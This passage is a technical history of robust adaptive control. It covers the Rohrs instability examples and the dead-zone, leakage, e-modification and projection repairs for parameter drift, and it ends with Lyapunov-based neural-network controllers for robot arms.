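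Rohrs and his co-authors started the gains at 1.14 and −0.65, values at which the loop is stable, and varied the command r and a disturbance d added to the measured output.

| Command r | Disturbance d | Time plotted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | gains drift, then unstable |
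| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | k₂ drifts, then unstable |

They attribute these results to what they call an infinite-gain operator in the update law. Suppose the tracking error and a measured signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes A and C and a phase difference ψ. The product of these sine waves averages ½AC cos ψ. A gain that accumulates this product grows steadily, although both signals are bounded.

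How the loop fails depends on the frequency. At 16.1 radians per second the plant lags by 180 degrees, so the growing response in the feedback loop reinforces the wave that caused it, and the loop fails quickly. At other frequencies, the gains drift until the loop becomes unstable. The paper describes the drift as the more worrying problem. A designer can keep fast sine waves out of the commands but cannot control disturbances, such as the hum from the electricity supply that is present in most equipment.

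Åström disagreed about the cause in a commentary printed directly after the article by Rohrs and colleagues. He argued that a constant command cannot determine two gains, and summed up the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data." In this example, the output settles at the right value whenever k₁ + k₂ = ½, so the gains can slide along this line, with k₂ falling and k₁ rising, while the average output stays correct. A slow, sufficiently strong sine-wave command determines both gains and stops the slide. If the designer can't count on such a command, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, add small test signals or stop adapting.

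The last case in the table shows why the two explanations are compatible. With r = 0, k₁ cannot change, and k₂ falls at a rate equal to the square of the measured output, as in the drift example. The same calculation gives (1 − 2k₂)³ ≈ 6d²t. For d = 3, k₂ reaches −17 after about 800 seconds, which agrees with a simulation that became unstable within 1,120 seconds.

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) had reported an earlier and more alarming version of the result, in which disturbances of a few millionths caused instability. By the same calculation, a constant disturbance of 0.000003 would take about 25 million years to push k₂ to its limit. In their next report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked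 Bernie Cyr and Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations, and used the much larger disturbances in the table. They still maintained that a disturbance of any size causes instability if it lasts long enough. That is correct for this rule, but the time it takes matters a good deal to an engineer.

Stability also depends on how far the plant's neglected behaviour is from the designer's model. In a further simulation, the second factor was replaced with the less damped 100/(s² + 8s + 100). In this case k₂ has to drift only to about −4.4 for the loop to become unstable, and a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t destabilized it in roughly the same time as a disturbance five times as large had in the earlier simulation.

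The researchers concluded in 1982 and 1983 that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control." By 1985 they had softened this view and accepted the algorithms where a stable backup controller or some other safety net was available. They also acknowledged that sufficient excitation might overcome some of the problems, but warned that this might work only when modelling errors or disturbances were extremely small.

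Anderson objects to a different step in the reasoning. Unmodelled dynamics destroy the positive-real property that the proofs need, but that property is sufficient for stability, not necessary, so a loop without it can still be stable. For example, the redesigned law remains stable for small enough constant commands on the second-order plant for which Parks's proof fails, Z = 1/(s² + s + 1).

For slow learning, one can say more. If the command is R sin ωt and the gain barely changes during one cycle, averaging over the cycle shows that the parameter error changes at the rate

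−g · (R²/2) · Re Z(jω) · θ̃

where Re Z(jω) is positive when the plant lags by less than 90 degrees at that frequency. For this plant, the gain moves in the right direction when the command is slower than one radian per second and in the wrong direction when it is faster. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) used averaging to derive a stability criterion for slow adaptation. Such a criterion is more realistic than positive realness at all frequencies, but it depends on the signals as well as the plant. A designer who relies on it must know something about the commands in advance, and must give up fast learning.

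### Boundedness without a usable size

Anderson also criticizes the theorems themselves, because a proof that all signals stay bounded still allows transients too large for any real machine to survive.

The drift example, without its disturbance or lags, shows how this can happen. The plant is dx/dt = ax + u, with a unknown, and the controller uses u = −θx and dθ/dt = x². The quantity x² + (θ − a)² then stays constant. If a = 100, θ = 0 and x = 0.001 at the start, x climbs to 100 by the time θ reaches a, then falls to zero. All signals are bounded and the error converges, as the theorem guarantees, but x first grows to 100,000 times its initial value. Starting x at one millionth would give the same peak. The designer cannot calculate the peak beforehand, because it equals the unknown a.

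Faster learning reduces the peak. With dθ/dt = γx², the peak is a/√γ, so raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers it from 100 to 10. But Ioannou and Kokotovic's simulations show that fast learning can destabilize a plant with a neglected lag, so a designer cannot simply raise γ until the transient is acceptable.

Boundedness also does not determine how the signals behave after the transient. Praly (1988) studied a simple adaptive controller on a disturbed first-order plant and warned that "bounded" does not mean "stable" or "satisfactory", because the loop can keep oscillating unacceptably.

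The designer needs prior knowledge of the plant to get a bound of useful size. Rantzer (2004), in *l2 gain bounded adaptive control of a first order linear system*, cites a proof that no single feedback law can limit the ratio of state size to disturbance size for all first-order linear plants unless the designer knows a limit on the parameters in advance. Rantzer proved that a standard adaptive controller that clips its estimate at such a limit keeps this ratio bounded, and that the bound grows at most in proportion to the limit. A designer who knows only that the parameter a is below 1,000 therefore gets a bound up to about ten times as large as one who knows that it is below 100.

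## Dead zones, leakage and projection, 1982 to 1987

Rantzer's controller keeps its estimate finite by clipping it at a known limit. Clipping, or projection, is one of four standard repairs for parameter drift, along with the dead zone, sigma-modification and e-modification. Control theorists worked out most of them in the 1980s. All four change only the controller's update law. Kim (2003), in *Improved Methods in Neural Network-Based Adaptive Output Feedback Control*, describes their common aim as making dV/dt negative once the parameters go beyond certain bounds.

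The drifting plant dx/dt = 2x + u + d is simple enough to compare them exactly. With u = −(θ + 1)x the loop follows dx/dt = (1 − θ)x + d, and the original law dθ/dt = x² can raise θ but never lower it. Take

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/2

The value θ* was 2 in the earlier calculation, but any fixed value above 1 will do, since every such gain stabilizes the plant. Then

dV/dt = −(θ* − 1)x² + xd

The disturbance can make this positive when x is small.

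### The dead zone

A small tracking error may consist mostly of disturbance, and a controller that learns from it is fitting its parameters to the disturbance. A dead zone stops the learning while the error is below a set size x₀:

dθ/dt = x² if |x| > x₀, and 0 otherwise

The designer needs a limit on the disturbance to choose x₀. If d never exceeds 1 in size and θ* = 6, then dV/dt = −5x² + xd, which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.2, so x₀ = 0.2 is large enough. Under a constant disturbance of 1, θ climbs for about 40 seconds and stops at 6, where x has fallen to 0.2.

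The proof has to account for the inside of the zone, where x can still move and V can still rise. Narendra and Peterson solved this in their 1981 report by changing V. Inside the zone, they replaced the part of V that depends on the error with its value at the edge. The parameters do not move there either, so V is constant. If the zone is slightly larger than the minimum, V falls at no less than a fixed rate outside it, so the total time spent learning is finite. Every period of learning that ends does so at the edge of the zone, where it began, so the error part of V is the same as before and the parameter error must have shrunk.

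For a plant with several measured states, they defined the zone by eᵀPe ≤ E₀, where the matrix P sets the error part of V. The smallest safe size is

E₀ = 4λ₁³w₀²/λ₂²

Here w₀ is the limit on the disturbance, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of P, and λ₂ is the smallest eigenvalue of a second matrix Q, which sets how fast the error part of V falls without a disturbance. For the drifting plant with θ* = 6, P is 1 and Q is 10, so E₀ = 0.04, which again corresponds to |x| = 0.2.

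The calculation is harder when the controller can measure only the plant's output. The disturbance then reaches the error signal through the unknown plant, so the designer must also know limits on the plant's coefficients. In *Bounded error adaptive control*, Peterson and Narendra (1982) published a proof that all signals in this case stay bounded even when a bounded disturbance corrupts the measured output.

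Their 1981 simulations suggest that the formula gives a larger dead zone than necessary. For a second-order plant with a disturbance of 4 sin t, the formula gave a zone of 4.87. With no command and no dead zone, the output error went to zero while the parameters grew without bound. Zones of 5 and 2 both stopped the drift, and the zone of 2 left a smaller output error, although the proof does not cover a zone that small. In another simulation, a command of 40 cos 5t left a smaller final parameter error than one of 16 cos 5t.

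A dead zone also ignores errors the controller could have corrected. A roll autopilot with a dead zone of 0.2 may hold a roll rate of 3.8 indefinitely when the pilot has commanded 4, even in still air.

### Sigma-modification

Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed a law in 1982 that needs no limit on the disturbance. It adds a constant pull of the parameters toward zero:

dθ/dt = x² − σθ

Engineers also call this leakage, because θ accumulates x² like a tank that is being filled while it leaks. For a general gradient law the formula is dθ/dt = −γ(φe + σθ). The leak adds one term to dV/dt:

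−σθ(θ − θ*) = −σ(θ − θ*/2)² + σθ*²/4

This term is negative when θ is below 0 or above θ*, and it grows more negative as θ moves farther outside that range, which stops the drift. Between 0 and θ* it is positive, because the leak pulls θ away from θ*.

With θ* = 2, the whole derivative is

dV/dt = −x² + xd − σ(θ − 1)² + σ

For d = 1 and σ = 0.01, V can rise only inside an ellipse spanning −0.01 to 1.01 in x and −4.1 to 6.1 in θ. The curves of constant V are circles around x = 0, θ = 2, and the smallest one that contains the ellipse has a radius of about 6.1. The proof therefore guarantees that x eventually stays within about 6.1 of zero.

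At the actual resting point, x = 1/(θ − 1) and x² = 0.01θ, so θ(θ − 1)² = 100, which gives θ ≈ 5.3 and x ≈ 0.23. The guaranteed limit is about 26 times this error. To calculate the limit, the designer has to assume a size for the disturbance and a value of θ*, although the controller runs without either.

Leakage leaves an error even when there is no disturbance. The original law would bring x to zero, but the leak keeps lowering θ until the plant is on the verge of instability, and x must stay large enough to offset the leak. The loop settles at θ = 1 and x² = σ, so |x| = 0.1. Ioannou and Kokotovic gave the same estimate for their own example, an output error of order √σ when the designer's model is exact.

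Before x settles at that resting point, it can rise well above its resting value. Suppose x and θ both start at 1. The original law brings x to zero and leaves θ at 2. With sigma-modification, θ also rises to almost 2 but then leaks away, falling below 1 after about 70 seconds. The loop is now unstable, but x is so small that the instability is not yet visible. At about 160 seconds, x shoots up to about 0.6 before the law raises θ again. Smaller bursts follow until x settles at 0.1. In practice, noise would keep x from becoming so small, so the bursts would come sooner and be weaker. Sigma-modification, the repair for drift, thus causes a form of the bursting that Åström described.

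Ioannou and Kokotovic accepted this loss because they were mainly worried about unmodelled dynamics. They suggested making σ as large as the designer's upper bound on the neglected lag, so a designer who trusts the model more can use a weaker leak. In their simulations of a plant with a growth rate of 4 and a neglected lag of 0.05 seconds, the command 3 sin 10t made the output error grow without bound when σ was 0, 0.02 or 0.06, but the error stayed bounded when σ was 0.08.

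Leakage did not always keep the error bounded. With the slower command 3 sin 2t, no positive σ did so once they raised the lag to 0.08 seconds, or once they raised the initial error from 1 to 2.5 with the lag at 0.05 seconds. Their theorem guarantees that the signals reach a bounded region only if they start within a certain distance of it, and *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984), the journal version, keeps that condition. By contrast, the calculation above, for an exact model with a bounded disturbance, holds from any starting point.

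### E-modification

The steady error that leakage causes in the ideal case prompted the next repair, according to Kim. Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, gave the error a "dual role". It drives the learning, as before, and it also sets the strength of the pull toward zero:

dθ/dt = x² − σ|x|θ

The added term in dV/dt is the one from sigma-modification multiplied by |x|. With θ* = 2, the result is

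dV/dt = −x² + xd − σ|x|(θ − 1)² + σ|x|

V can therefore rise only while |x| + σ(θ − 1)² is less than |d| + σ. For d = 1 and σ = 0.01, θ can then be up to about 10 away from 1, compared with about 5 for sigma-modification. The pull is weaker whenever |x| is below 1, so θ moves farther before the pull stops it. At the resting point, x = 0.01θ and x = 1/(θ − 1), so θ(θ − 1) = 100, which gives θ ≈ 10.5 and x ≈ 0.105.

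Without a disturbance, the pull on θ weakens as x shrinks. From x = 1 and θ = 1, the loop now brings x to zero and leaves θ at about 1.98, with no bursts afterwards. θ can settle at any value above 1, since nothing moves it once x is zero.

The loop has one other resting point, at θ = 1 and |x| = 0.01, where learning and leakage balance. It settles there only if it starts within about 0.01 of that point, so the flaw hardly matters in this example, but it shows that the new law does not guarantee zero error in the ideal case. For that case in general, Narendra and Annaswamy claim only that the solutions stay bounded. In the 1986 conference version, they add that the errors converge to zero from any starting point if the command is sufficiently exciting. The title's "without persistent excitation" means that the law does not need exciting signals to be robust against disturbances.

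Like sigma-modification, e-modification needs no limit on the disturbance or the parameters, but the designer still has to choose σ. Lavretsky describes both terms as damping on the parameters and notes that more damping slows adaptation.

### Projection

A designer who knows roughly how large the right parameters can be doesn't need to apply leakage to parameters of a reasonable size. In *Stable Model Reference Adaptive Control in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*, Kreisselmeier and Narendra (1981) used a leak that switches on only when the parameter vector becomes longer than a known limit on the length of the ideal one. Below that limit, the original law is unchanged, so the error still goes to zero when there is no disturbance.

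The leak bounds the parameters, but Kreisselmeier and Narendra still had to prove that the plant's state stays bounded. They found slow growth harder to rule out than rapid growth. They argued that a state growing without limit must at some point stay large for a long time. During that time the disturbance is small compared with the state, so the argument for the undisturbed loop applies and the state shrinks, which contradicts the assumption of unlimited growth.

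The smooth projection operator removes the part of an update that would carry the parameters out of an allowed set. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, set out its properties in full. The designer describes the set with a convex function f(θ), meaning that the graph of f never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For example,

f(θ) = (‖θ‖² − 16)/9

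is zero when the parameter vector has length 4 and one when it has length 5. The inner set, where f ≤ 0, should contain every value that the ideal parameters might have. The outer set, where f ≤ 1, is the one the parameters must never leave. Between them, where 0 < f ≤ 1, lies the boundary layer.

Let y be the update that the original law would make, and ∇f the gradient of f, which points straight outward. The new law is dθ/dt = Proj(θ, y). In the boundary layer, if y has an outward part (∇fᵀy > 0),

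Proj(θ, y) = y − f(θ) · ∇f(∇fᵀy)/‖∇f‖²

In all other cases Proj(θ, y) = y. When the operator does change the update, it subtracts a fraction f of the outward part and leaves the sideways part unchanged. With two parameters at θ = (4.5, 0), f is about 0.47, so an update of (1, 1) becomes (0.53, 1), while the inward update (−1, 1) is unchanged. Because f grows smoothly from zero to one across the layer, the update never jumps as the parameters move through it.

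Parameters that start in the outer set cannot leave it. While the operator is active, f changes at the rate

df/dt = ∇fᵀProj(θ, y) = (1 − f)∇fᵀy

which is zero at the outer edge, where f = 1.

The remaining question is whether this interference can spoil the Lyapunov argument. Since dθ/dt is now Proj(θ, y) instead of y, dV/dt gains the term (θ − θ*)ᵀ(Proj(θ, y) − y). Lavretsky and colleagues prove that this is never positive if θ* is in the inner set. When the operator does nothing, the term is zero. When it is active, the term equals

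−f(θ) · (θ − θ*)ᵀ∇f · (∇fᵀy)/‖∇f‖²

In the boundary layer f(θ) is positive, and ∇fᵀy is positive because the operator acts only on outward updates. That leaves (θ − θ*)ᵀ∇f. Consider a point that has moved a fraction λ of the way from θ to θ*. By convexity,

f(θ + λ(θ* − θ)) ≤ f(θ) + λ(f(θ*) − f(θ))

Subtracting f(θ), dividing by λ and letting λ go to zero gives (θ* − θ)ᵀ∇f ≤ f(θ*) − f(θ). The right side is negative because f(θ*) ≤ 0 and f(θ) > 0. So (θ − θ*)ᵀ∇f is positive, and the whole term is negative.

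At any point in the boundary layer, θ* lies on the inward side, so removing outward motion can't take the parameters farther from θ* than the original update would have. Lavretsky points out that projection therefore keeps the original limit on the tracking error, beyond which V falls, and also bounds the parameters. By contrast, the leak in sigma-modification can pull θ away from θ*.

If a matrix Γ sets different learning speeds for the parameters, V weights the parameter errors by the inverse of Γ, and the operator's formula must use the same weighting to measure the outward direction. Lavretsky and colleagues give this version of the formula and prove the corresponding inequality.

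The proof depends on θ* being in the inner set. Suppose there is one parameter, its ideal value is 7, and the operator has stopped it at 5. If the original update is y = 1, the added term is (5 − 7)(0 − 1) = 2, so the operator now hinders the decrease in V. A limit of 0.5 would be too low for the drifting plant, which needs a gain above 1 to be stable. θ would stop at 0.5 and x would grow like e^(t/2). A limit of 5 is safe, and x settles at 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25 when d = 1.

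### The four repairs on the same plant

The table compares the laws under a constant disturbance of 1 and under no disturbance, with θ starting at zero and x slightly above zero. The last column is for the earlier actuator with two lags of 0.05 seconds, which makes the loop unstable once θ passes 31.4. It gives the constant disturbance at which θ would settle at exactly 31.4.

| Update law | θ for d = 1 | x for d = 1 | Outcome for d = 0 | Disturbance that brings θ to 31.4 |
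|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | grows without limit | tends to 0 | x reaches 0 | any, given time |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | x reaches 0 | 6.1 |
| Sigma-modification, σ = 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.23 | x rests at 0.1, θ at 1 | 17 |
| E-modification, σ = 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.105 | x reaches 0, θ stops near 2 | 9.5 |
| Projection with limit 5 | 5 | 0.25 | x reaches 0 | none |

The dead zone does better here without a disturbance than it would in general, because the controller only has to hold x at zero, and any gain above 1 does that without further learning. A controller that follows a command can be left with a lasting error of any size within the zone, as the roll autopilot was.

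With a disturbance of 1, every resting point satisfies x = 1/(θ − 1), whichever repair the designer chooses. A smaller error therefore always means a higher gain, closer to the value at which the neglected lags destabilize the loop. E-modification has the smallest error in the table because it allows more drift, but its gain reaches 31.4 with a little over half the disturbance that sigma-modification can tolerate.

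Each repair ensures boundedness but reduces accuracy or requires prior knowledge. The dead zone requires a known limit on the disturbance and leaves small errors uncorrected. Sigma-modification needs no such limit, but it prevents exact tracking even under perfect conditions. E-modification recovers most of that accuracy but holds the parameters less firmly. Projection loses no accuracy in the ideal case, provided that the designer knows where the right parameters lie. This condition is often the easiest to accept for an aeroplane, because wind-tunnel tests and physics set plausible limits on the gains. It is harder to justify for parameters without a physical meaning.

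The proofs also don't show whether the bound is low enough. In the actuator example, a projection limit of 40 would satisfy the theorem, but θ would still drift past 31.4. A useful limit has to lie between 1 and 31.4, and finding the upper end requires some knowledge of the lags that the model leaves out.

Narendra and Peterson suggested using a dead zone together with a limit on the parameters, as did Kreisselmeier and Narendra. The dead zone would stop the drift as long as the disturbance stayed within its assumed bound, and the limit on the parameters would still hold if the disturbance were larger.

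Machine learning has methods closely related to all these devices. Gaudio and colleagues match sigma-modification with a penalty on the size of the parameters, which is the source of weight decay, and projection with projected gradient descent, which moves an estimate back to the nearest allowed point after each step. They compare the dead zone with early stopping, in which engineers end training when the error on separate validation data begins to rise. Early stopping ends learning permanently, while a controller with a dead zone starts learning again whenever the error leaves the zone. In machine learning these devices mainly protect a trained model against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data), whereas in a control loop they keep V from rising while the machine is running.

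### Information and confinement

A repair that keeps parameters bounded does not make them correct. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, expresses the difference through the curvature of a loss. Add up the squared prediction errors ½(φᵀθ − y)² over a stretch of time, where y is now the measured output. The curvature of this total, as a function of θ, is the matrix

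G = ∫ φφᵀ dt

The matrix G also appears in the definition of persistent excitation. If G is positive in every direction, the loss has a single lowest point and the data determine all the parameters. If G is zero in some direction, the loss is flat along it, and the data cannot distinguish between parameter values that differ only in that direction. With random measurement noise, G divided by the noise variance is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine parameters.

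Sigma-modification is gradient descent on this loss with an added penalty, σ‖θ‖²/2. The penalty adds σ to the curvature in every direction, so the loss always has a single lowest point. But, as Patil puts it, "the observations have not become more informative." The extra curvature comes from the designer's penalty, which pulls the parameters toward zero whether or not small values are right. E-modification adds a similar pull that fades as the error shrinks. Projection excludes some parameter values without adding curvature, so the choice among the remaining values depends on the data.

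The roll autopilot, for example, has ideal gains of −5/3 and 4/3. But at a steady command of 4, where the regressor is (4, 4), every pair of gains that adds up to −1/3 fits the data perfectly. The penalty selects the smallest such pair, −1/6 and −1/6, which leaves each gain 1.5 away from its ideal value.

These gains are also unsafe, because with fixed gains the aeroplane is unstable whenever θ₁, the gain on the roll rate, is above −1/3. Suppose the autopilot is tracking perfectly with gains of −1 and 2/3, and the law with γ = 2 includes leakage with σ = 0.01. The gains then drift toward −1/6 while tracking accuracy barely changes. After about 80 seconds θ₁ passes −1/3, and the loop begins to oscillate. The Lyapunov argument still bounds the oscillation, but leakage has moved the gains from a stable pair to an unstable one.

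E-modification would leave this autopilot's gains at −1 and 2/3, no closer to the ideal ones, because its pull vanishes when the tracking error does. Projection would also leave them there, as long as the pair is in the inner set.

Patil shows that random noise makes an estimate drift along the flat directions of the loss, where the data provide no information, while the data constrain it in the other directions. For the autopilot, the sum of the gains would stay near −1/3 while the individual gains moved apart. If a projection operator limits the length of the parameter vector to 5, θ₁ can still drift anywhere between about −3.7 and 3.4. An aeroplane with its gains frozen would be unstable over slightly more than half of that range, even though all of these gains are bounded and fit the steady flight data equally well.

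A more varied command makes the average loss curve strongly, which the repairs cannot do. When the pilot commands 4 sin(3t) and the aeroplane follows the reference model, the curvature is at least 1.2 per second in every direction, compared with the 0.01 that the penalty contributes. With the penalty included, the lowest point of the average loss is then less than 0.02 from the ideal gains, so the leak that was dangerous in steady flight causes only a slight bias.

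The pilot need not keep moving the stick if the controller stores useful measurements. In a method called concurrent learning, the controller stores past values of the regressor and the corresponding outputs, and keeps correcting its parameters to fit them. Patil shows that this adds −kθ̃ᵀGθ̃ to dV/dt, where k is a chosen gain and G is now the sum of φφᵀ over the stored measurements. Unlike the terms from leakage and projection, this term shrinks the parameter error itself, and if G has no flat directions, it shrinks the error in every direction.

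For the autopilot, two measurements are enough to determine both gains. The steady reading (4, 4) leaves one direction undetermined, but a stored reading from just after the pilot moved the stick, when the roll rate was 2 and the command was already 4, supplies the missing information. Patil's result assumes that the stored outputs are exact and that the ideal parameters stay constant. If ice or damage changes how the aeroplane responds, the old readings pull the gains toward outdated values, and the controller has to replace those readings with new ones.

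## Neural networks in control loops and in flight, 1990 to 2011

The repairs of the 1980s suit plants whose unknown part the designer can write as known signals multiplied by unknown constants. The designer must derive a new regressor for each type of robot arm, and some effects, such as friction in worn gears, may have no convenient formula. A neural network can approximate almost any continuous function, so around 1990 control researchers began putting small networks into control loops. Most papers on robots with such controllers offered no stability proof and relied on simulations, according to Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*. A smaller group extended the Lyapunov method to networks.

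### Training only the last layer

Robert Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine published one of the first of these controllers in 1991. Their network adds up fixed functions, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

f̂(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … = Wᵀφ(x)

Each φᵢ is a bell-shaped bump centred on a different point of the input space. The bumps never change, so φ is a regressor like any other, and the weights W are its parameters. But a finite number of bumps cannot reproduce an arbitrary function exactly. With the ideal weights W*,

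f(x) = W*ᵀφ(x) + ε(x)

and the fitting error ε is sure to be small only while x stays in the region that the bumps cover.

For one joint of a robot arm, let e be the desired angle minus the actual angle, and let r = de/dt + Λe be a filtered error that combines speed and position. (In this section r is the filtered error, not a pilot's command.) If r stays within ±0.05 and Λ is 5, e settles within ±0.01. The controller applies the torque

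τ = Wᵀφ(x) + Kr

where Kr is ordinary feedback and the network supplies the torque for friction, gravity and the desired motion. The error then follows

m · dr/dt = −Kr + W̃ᵀφ + ε + d

where m is the joint's inertia, W̃ = W* − W is the weight error and d is a disturbance. With V = mr²/2 + ‖W̃‖²/(2γ) and the law dW/dt = γφr, the terms in W̃ cancel, as they did for the autopilot. This leaves dV/dt = −Kr² + r(ε + d).

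The fitting error acts as a disturbance here, so it can make the weights drift. Lewis and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded if φ is persistently exciting, and they change the update law for the case where it is not. Marios Polycarpou and Petros Ioannou used projection in a similar controller in 1991.

In an arm with several joints, the inertia is a matrix that changes as the arm moves, which adds a term to dV/dt. For rigid arms, this term exactly cancels one from the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, because these forces do no work. The proof therefore does not require knowing the masses of the links.

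The number of fixed bumps needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. The controller's x contains five signals per joint, or ten for a two-joint arm. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Andrew Barron, which implies that the squared fitting error of a network with L fixed functions and n inputs cannot, in general, fall faster than 1/L^(2/n). At that rate, halving the squared error with ten inputs takes 32 times as many functions. Training the inner layer as well can avoid this limit, because it can move the functions to where they are needed.

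### The two-layer controller

Frank Lewis, Aydin Yeşildirek and Kai Liu developed the best-known controller of this kind in the mid-1990s. Its network is

f̂(x) = Wᵀσ(Uᵀx)

where U holds the inner weights, W the outer weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that each hidden unit applies to its input. (The book calls the inner weights V, a letter already in use here for the Lyapunov function.) For one joint, the torque is

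τ = Wᵀσ + Kr + K₂(‖Z‖ + B)r

where Z stands for all the weights together and B is a known limit on the size of the ideal ones. The update laws are

dW/dt = Fσr − Fσ′Uᵀx r − κF|r|W

dU/dt = Gx(σ′W)ᵀr − κG|r|U

Here σ′ holds the slopes of the hidden units, F and G set the learning speeds, and κ is a small positive number.

| Part of the controller | Origin |
|---|---|
| Fσr and Gx(σ′W)ᵀr | backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, with r in place of the output error |
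| −Fσ′Uᵀx r | the proof, to cancel part of a product of two weight errors |
| −κF\|r\|W and −κG\|r\|U | e-modification, to stop the weights drifting |
| K₂(‖Z‖ + B)r | the proof, to outweigh errors that grow with both r and the weight error |

Ordinary backpropagation needs the difference between the network's output and the correct output. The correct torque is unknown, so the controller uses the filtered error, which it can measure.

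The main difficulty with a two-layer network is that its output is not linear in U. To handle this, Lewis and colleagues expand σ around the current weights (second row of the table). Most of the resulting terms are linear in one weight error, and the update laws can cancel them, but one term, W̃ᵀσ′Ũᵀx, multiplies the errors of the two layers. Since Ũ = U* − U, this term splits into W̃ᵀσ′U*ᵀx and −W̃ᵀσ′Uᵀx. Everything in the second piece except W̃ is known, so an extra term in the law for W can cancel it. The first piece grows only in proportion to W̃, because U* is constant and bounded, so the proof can treat it as a disturbance.

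This correction can change the learning substantially. For one hidden unit with σ = tanh, x = 1, U = 0.5, W = 2, r = 0.1, F = G = 10 and κ = 0.01, backpropagation alone would raise W at a rate of 0.46. The correction subtracts 0.39 and e-modification subtracts 0.02, which leaves about 0.05, a tenth of the original rate. The inner weight U still rises at nearly its full rate of 1.57. When a unit of this kind operates in the nearly linear part of its curve, almost all the learning happens in the inner layer.

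The controller needs no training beforehand. Lewis and colleagues recommend starting with all weights at zero. The network then contributes nothing, and the feedback term Kr controls the arm until the network has learned something. But if all hidden units also have the same learning speeds, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Setting only W to zero and giving U random values avoids this. The stability theorem covers both starting points.

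### What the proof establishes

The Lyapunov function adds the errors of both layers to the energy-like term:

V = mr²/2 + ‖W̃‖²/(2F) + ‖Ũ‖²/(2G)

After the cancellations, Lewis and colleagues obtain

dV/dt ≤ −|r| · [K|r| + κ(‖Z̃‖ − C₃/2)² − C₀ − κC₃²/4]

where C₃ = B + C₁/κ. The constant C₀ collects the limits on the fitting error and the disturbance, along with part of the error from expanding σ. C₁ measures how strongly weight errors disturb the arm. V falls whenever the bracket is positive, which is certain if |r| exceeds

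(C₀ + κC₃²/4)/K

or if the weight error is large enough. Both r and the weights are therefore uniformly ultimately bounded. The threshold is a practical guide to the eventual size of r. The strict limit is larger, because r can grow while the weight error shrinks.

Suppose C₀ = 1, C₁ = 1, B = 10 and κ = 0.1. The threshold is then 11/K, the lowest that any choice of κ gives. Making κ ten times larger or smaller raises it to about 31/K. C₀ contributes only 1/K of the 11/K, so even a network that fitted perfectly would reduce the guaranteed threshold by less than a tenth. Lewis and colleagues correctly point out that a larger network reduces the fitting error and hence the bound, but in an example like this the size of the ideal weights matters far more.

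Raising K is the surest way to reduce the bound. However, as Lewis and colleagues note, ordinary feedback with a large K keeps a robot arm's error bounded without any network. The theorem therefore shows that the network does not destabilize the arm, but it does not show that the network improves tracking.

A second theorem in the book supports this reading. It replaces backpropagation in the inner layer with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the signals at its two ends are active together:

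dU/dt = G|r|xσᵀ − κG|r|U

The first term depends on the size of r but not on its sign, so the rule does not account for whether the torque was too large or too small. With e-modification and the extra feedback, Lewis and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for this rule, and they report that it often performs about as well. The guarantee thus depends more on feedback and on the pull toward zero than on the quality of the gradient.

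Later designs achieved zero tracking error by adding feedback that accumulates the sign of the error over time. This feedback reaches zero error even without a network. The network is included to get smaller transients with less control effort, and that benefit has to be shown in experiments.

### The region where the network can approximate

The theorem assumes that ideal weights exist and that the designer knows a limit B on their size, because B appears in the torque formula. Lewis and colleagues say such a limit exists in every practical situation, but the weights have no physical meaning that the designer could use to calculate it. The theorem also assumes that the controller measures every joint's position and speed, and that the motors deliver the commanded torque without delay. The most disputed assumption is that x stays in the region where the network can approximate f.

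The plant dx/dt = x³ + u shows why the region matters. Let u be −4x minus the output of a network whose bumps cover only |x| ≤ 1.5. The feedback term −4x alone returns x to zero from any point between −2 and 2. From x = 3, however, the cubic term exceeds the feedback, and x grows without limit in less than a tenth of a second. No update law can prevent this, because outside the region covered by the bumps the network's output is practically zero whatever its weights.

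Critics call many of these proofs circular because they use the network's small fitting error to show that the state stays bounded, but the error is small only if the state is already bounded. Sun and Zou (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, say that many published works face this "dilemma" because they assume the region without giving its size.

The standard reply relies on restricting the starting point and the gain. Lewis and colleagues require the desired motion to lie well inside the region, the initial error to be small enough for the state x to start inside it, and the gain K to be large enough that the threshold for |r| also lies inside. To leave the region, x would first have to reach its edge. The approximation holds until then, so the Lyapunov argument is valid up to that moment. If that argument shows that the error cannot reach the edge, x never leaves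 the region and the proof is not circular.

But r can grow even while V falls. One example has a single weight, with φ = 1, m = K = γ = 1, no fitting error, and a region that ends at |r| = 2. If r starts at 1 and the weight error at 10, V starts at 50.5 and falls, but r initially rises at a rate of 9 and passes 2 after about 0.12 seconds. Lewis and colleagues' proof for this ideal case does not rule out such an exit. They even count it as an advantage that their condition on the starting point does not involve the initial weights.

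A large enough gain K keeps r inside the region. While r is inside, V cannot exceed 50.5, so the weight error stays below about 10.05. With K above about 5, the feedback at |r| = 2 is stronger than anything this weight error can contribute, so r cannot leave. The defence against circularity therefore holds, provided the gain is large enough to allow for the initial weight error as well as disturbances.

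In practice, designers seldom check these conditions. Lewis and colleagues say designers need not determine the constants explicitly, and advise adding hidden units until simulations show no further improvement, which took ten units for their two-joint arm. The simulations then provide the evidence that the arm stays in the region.

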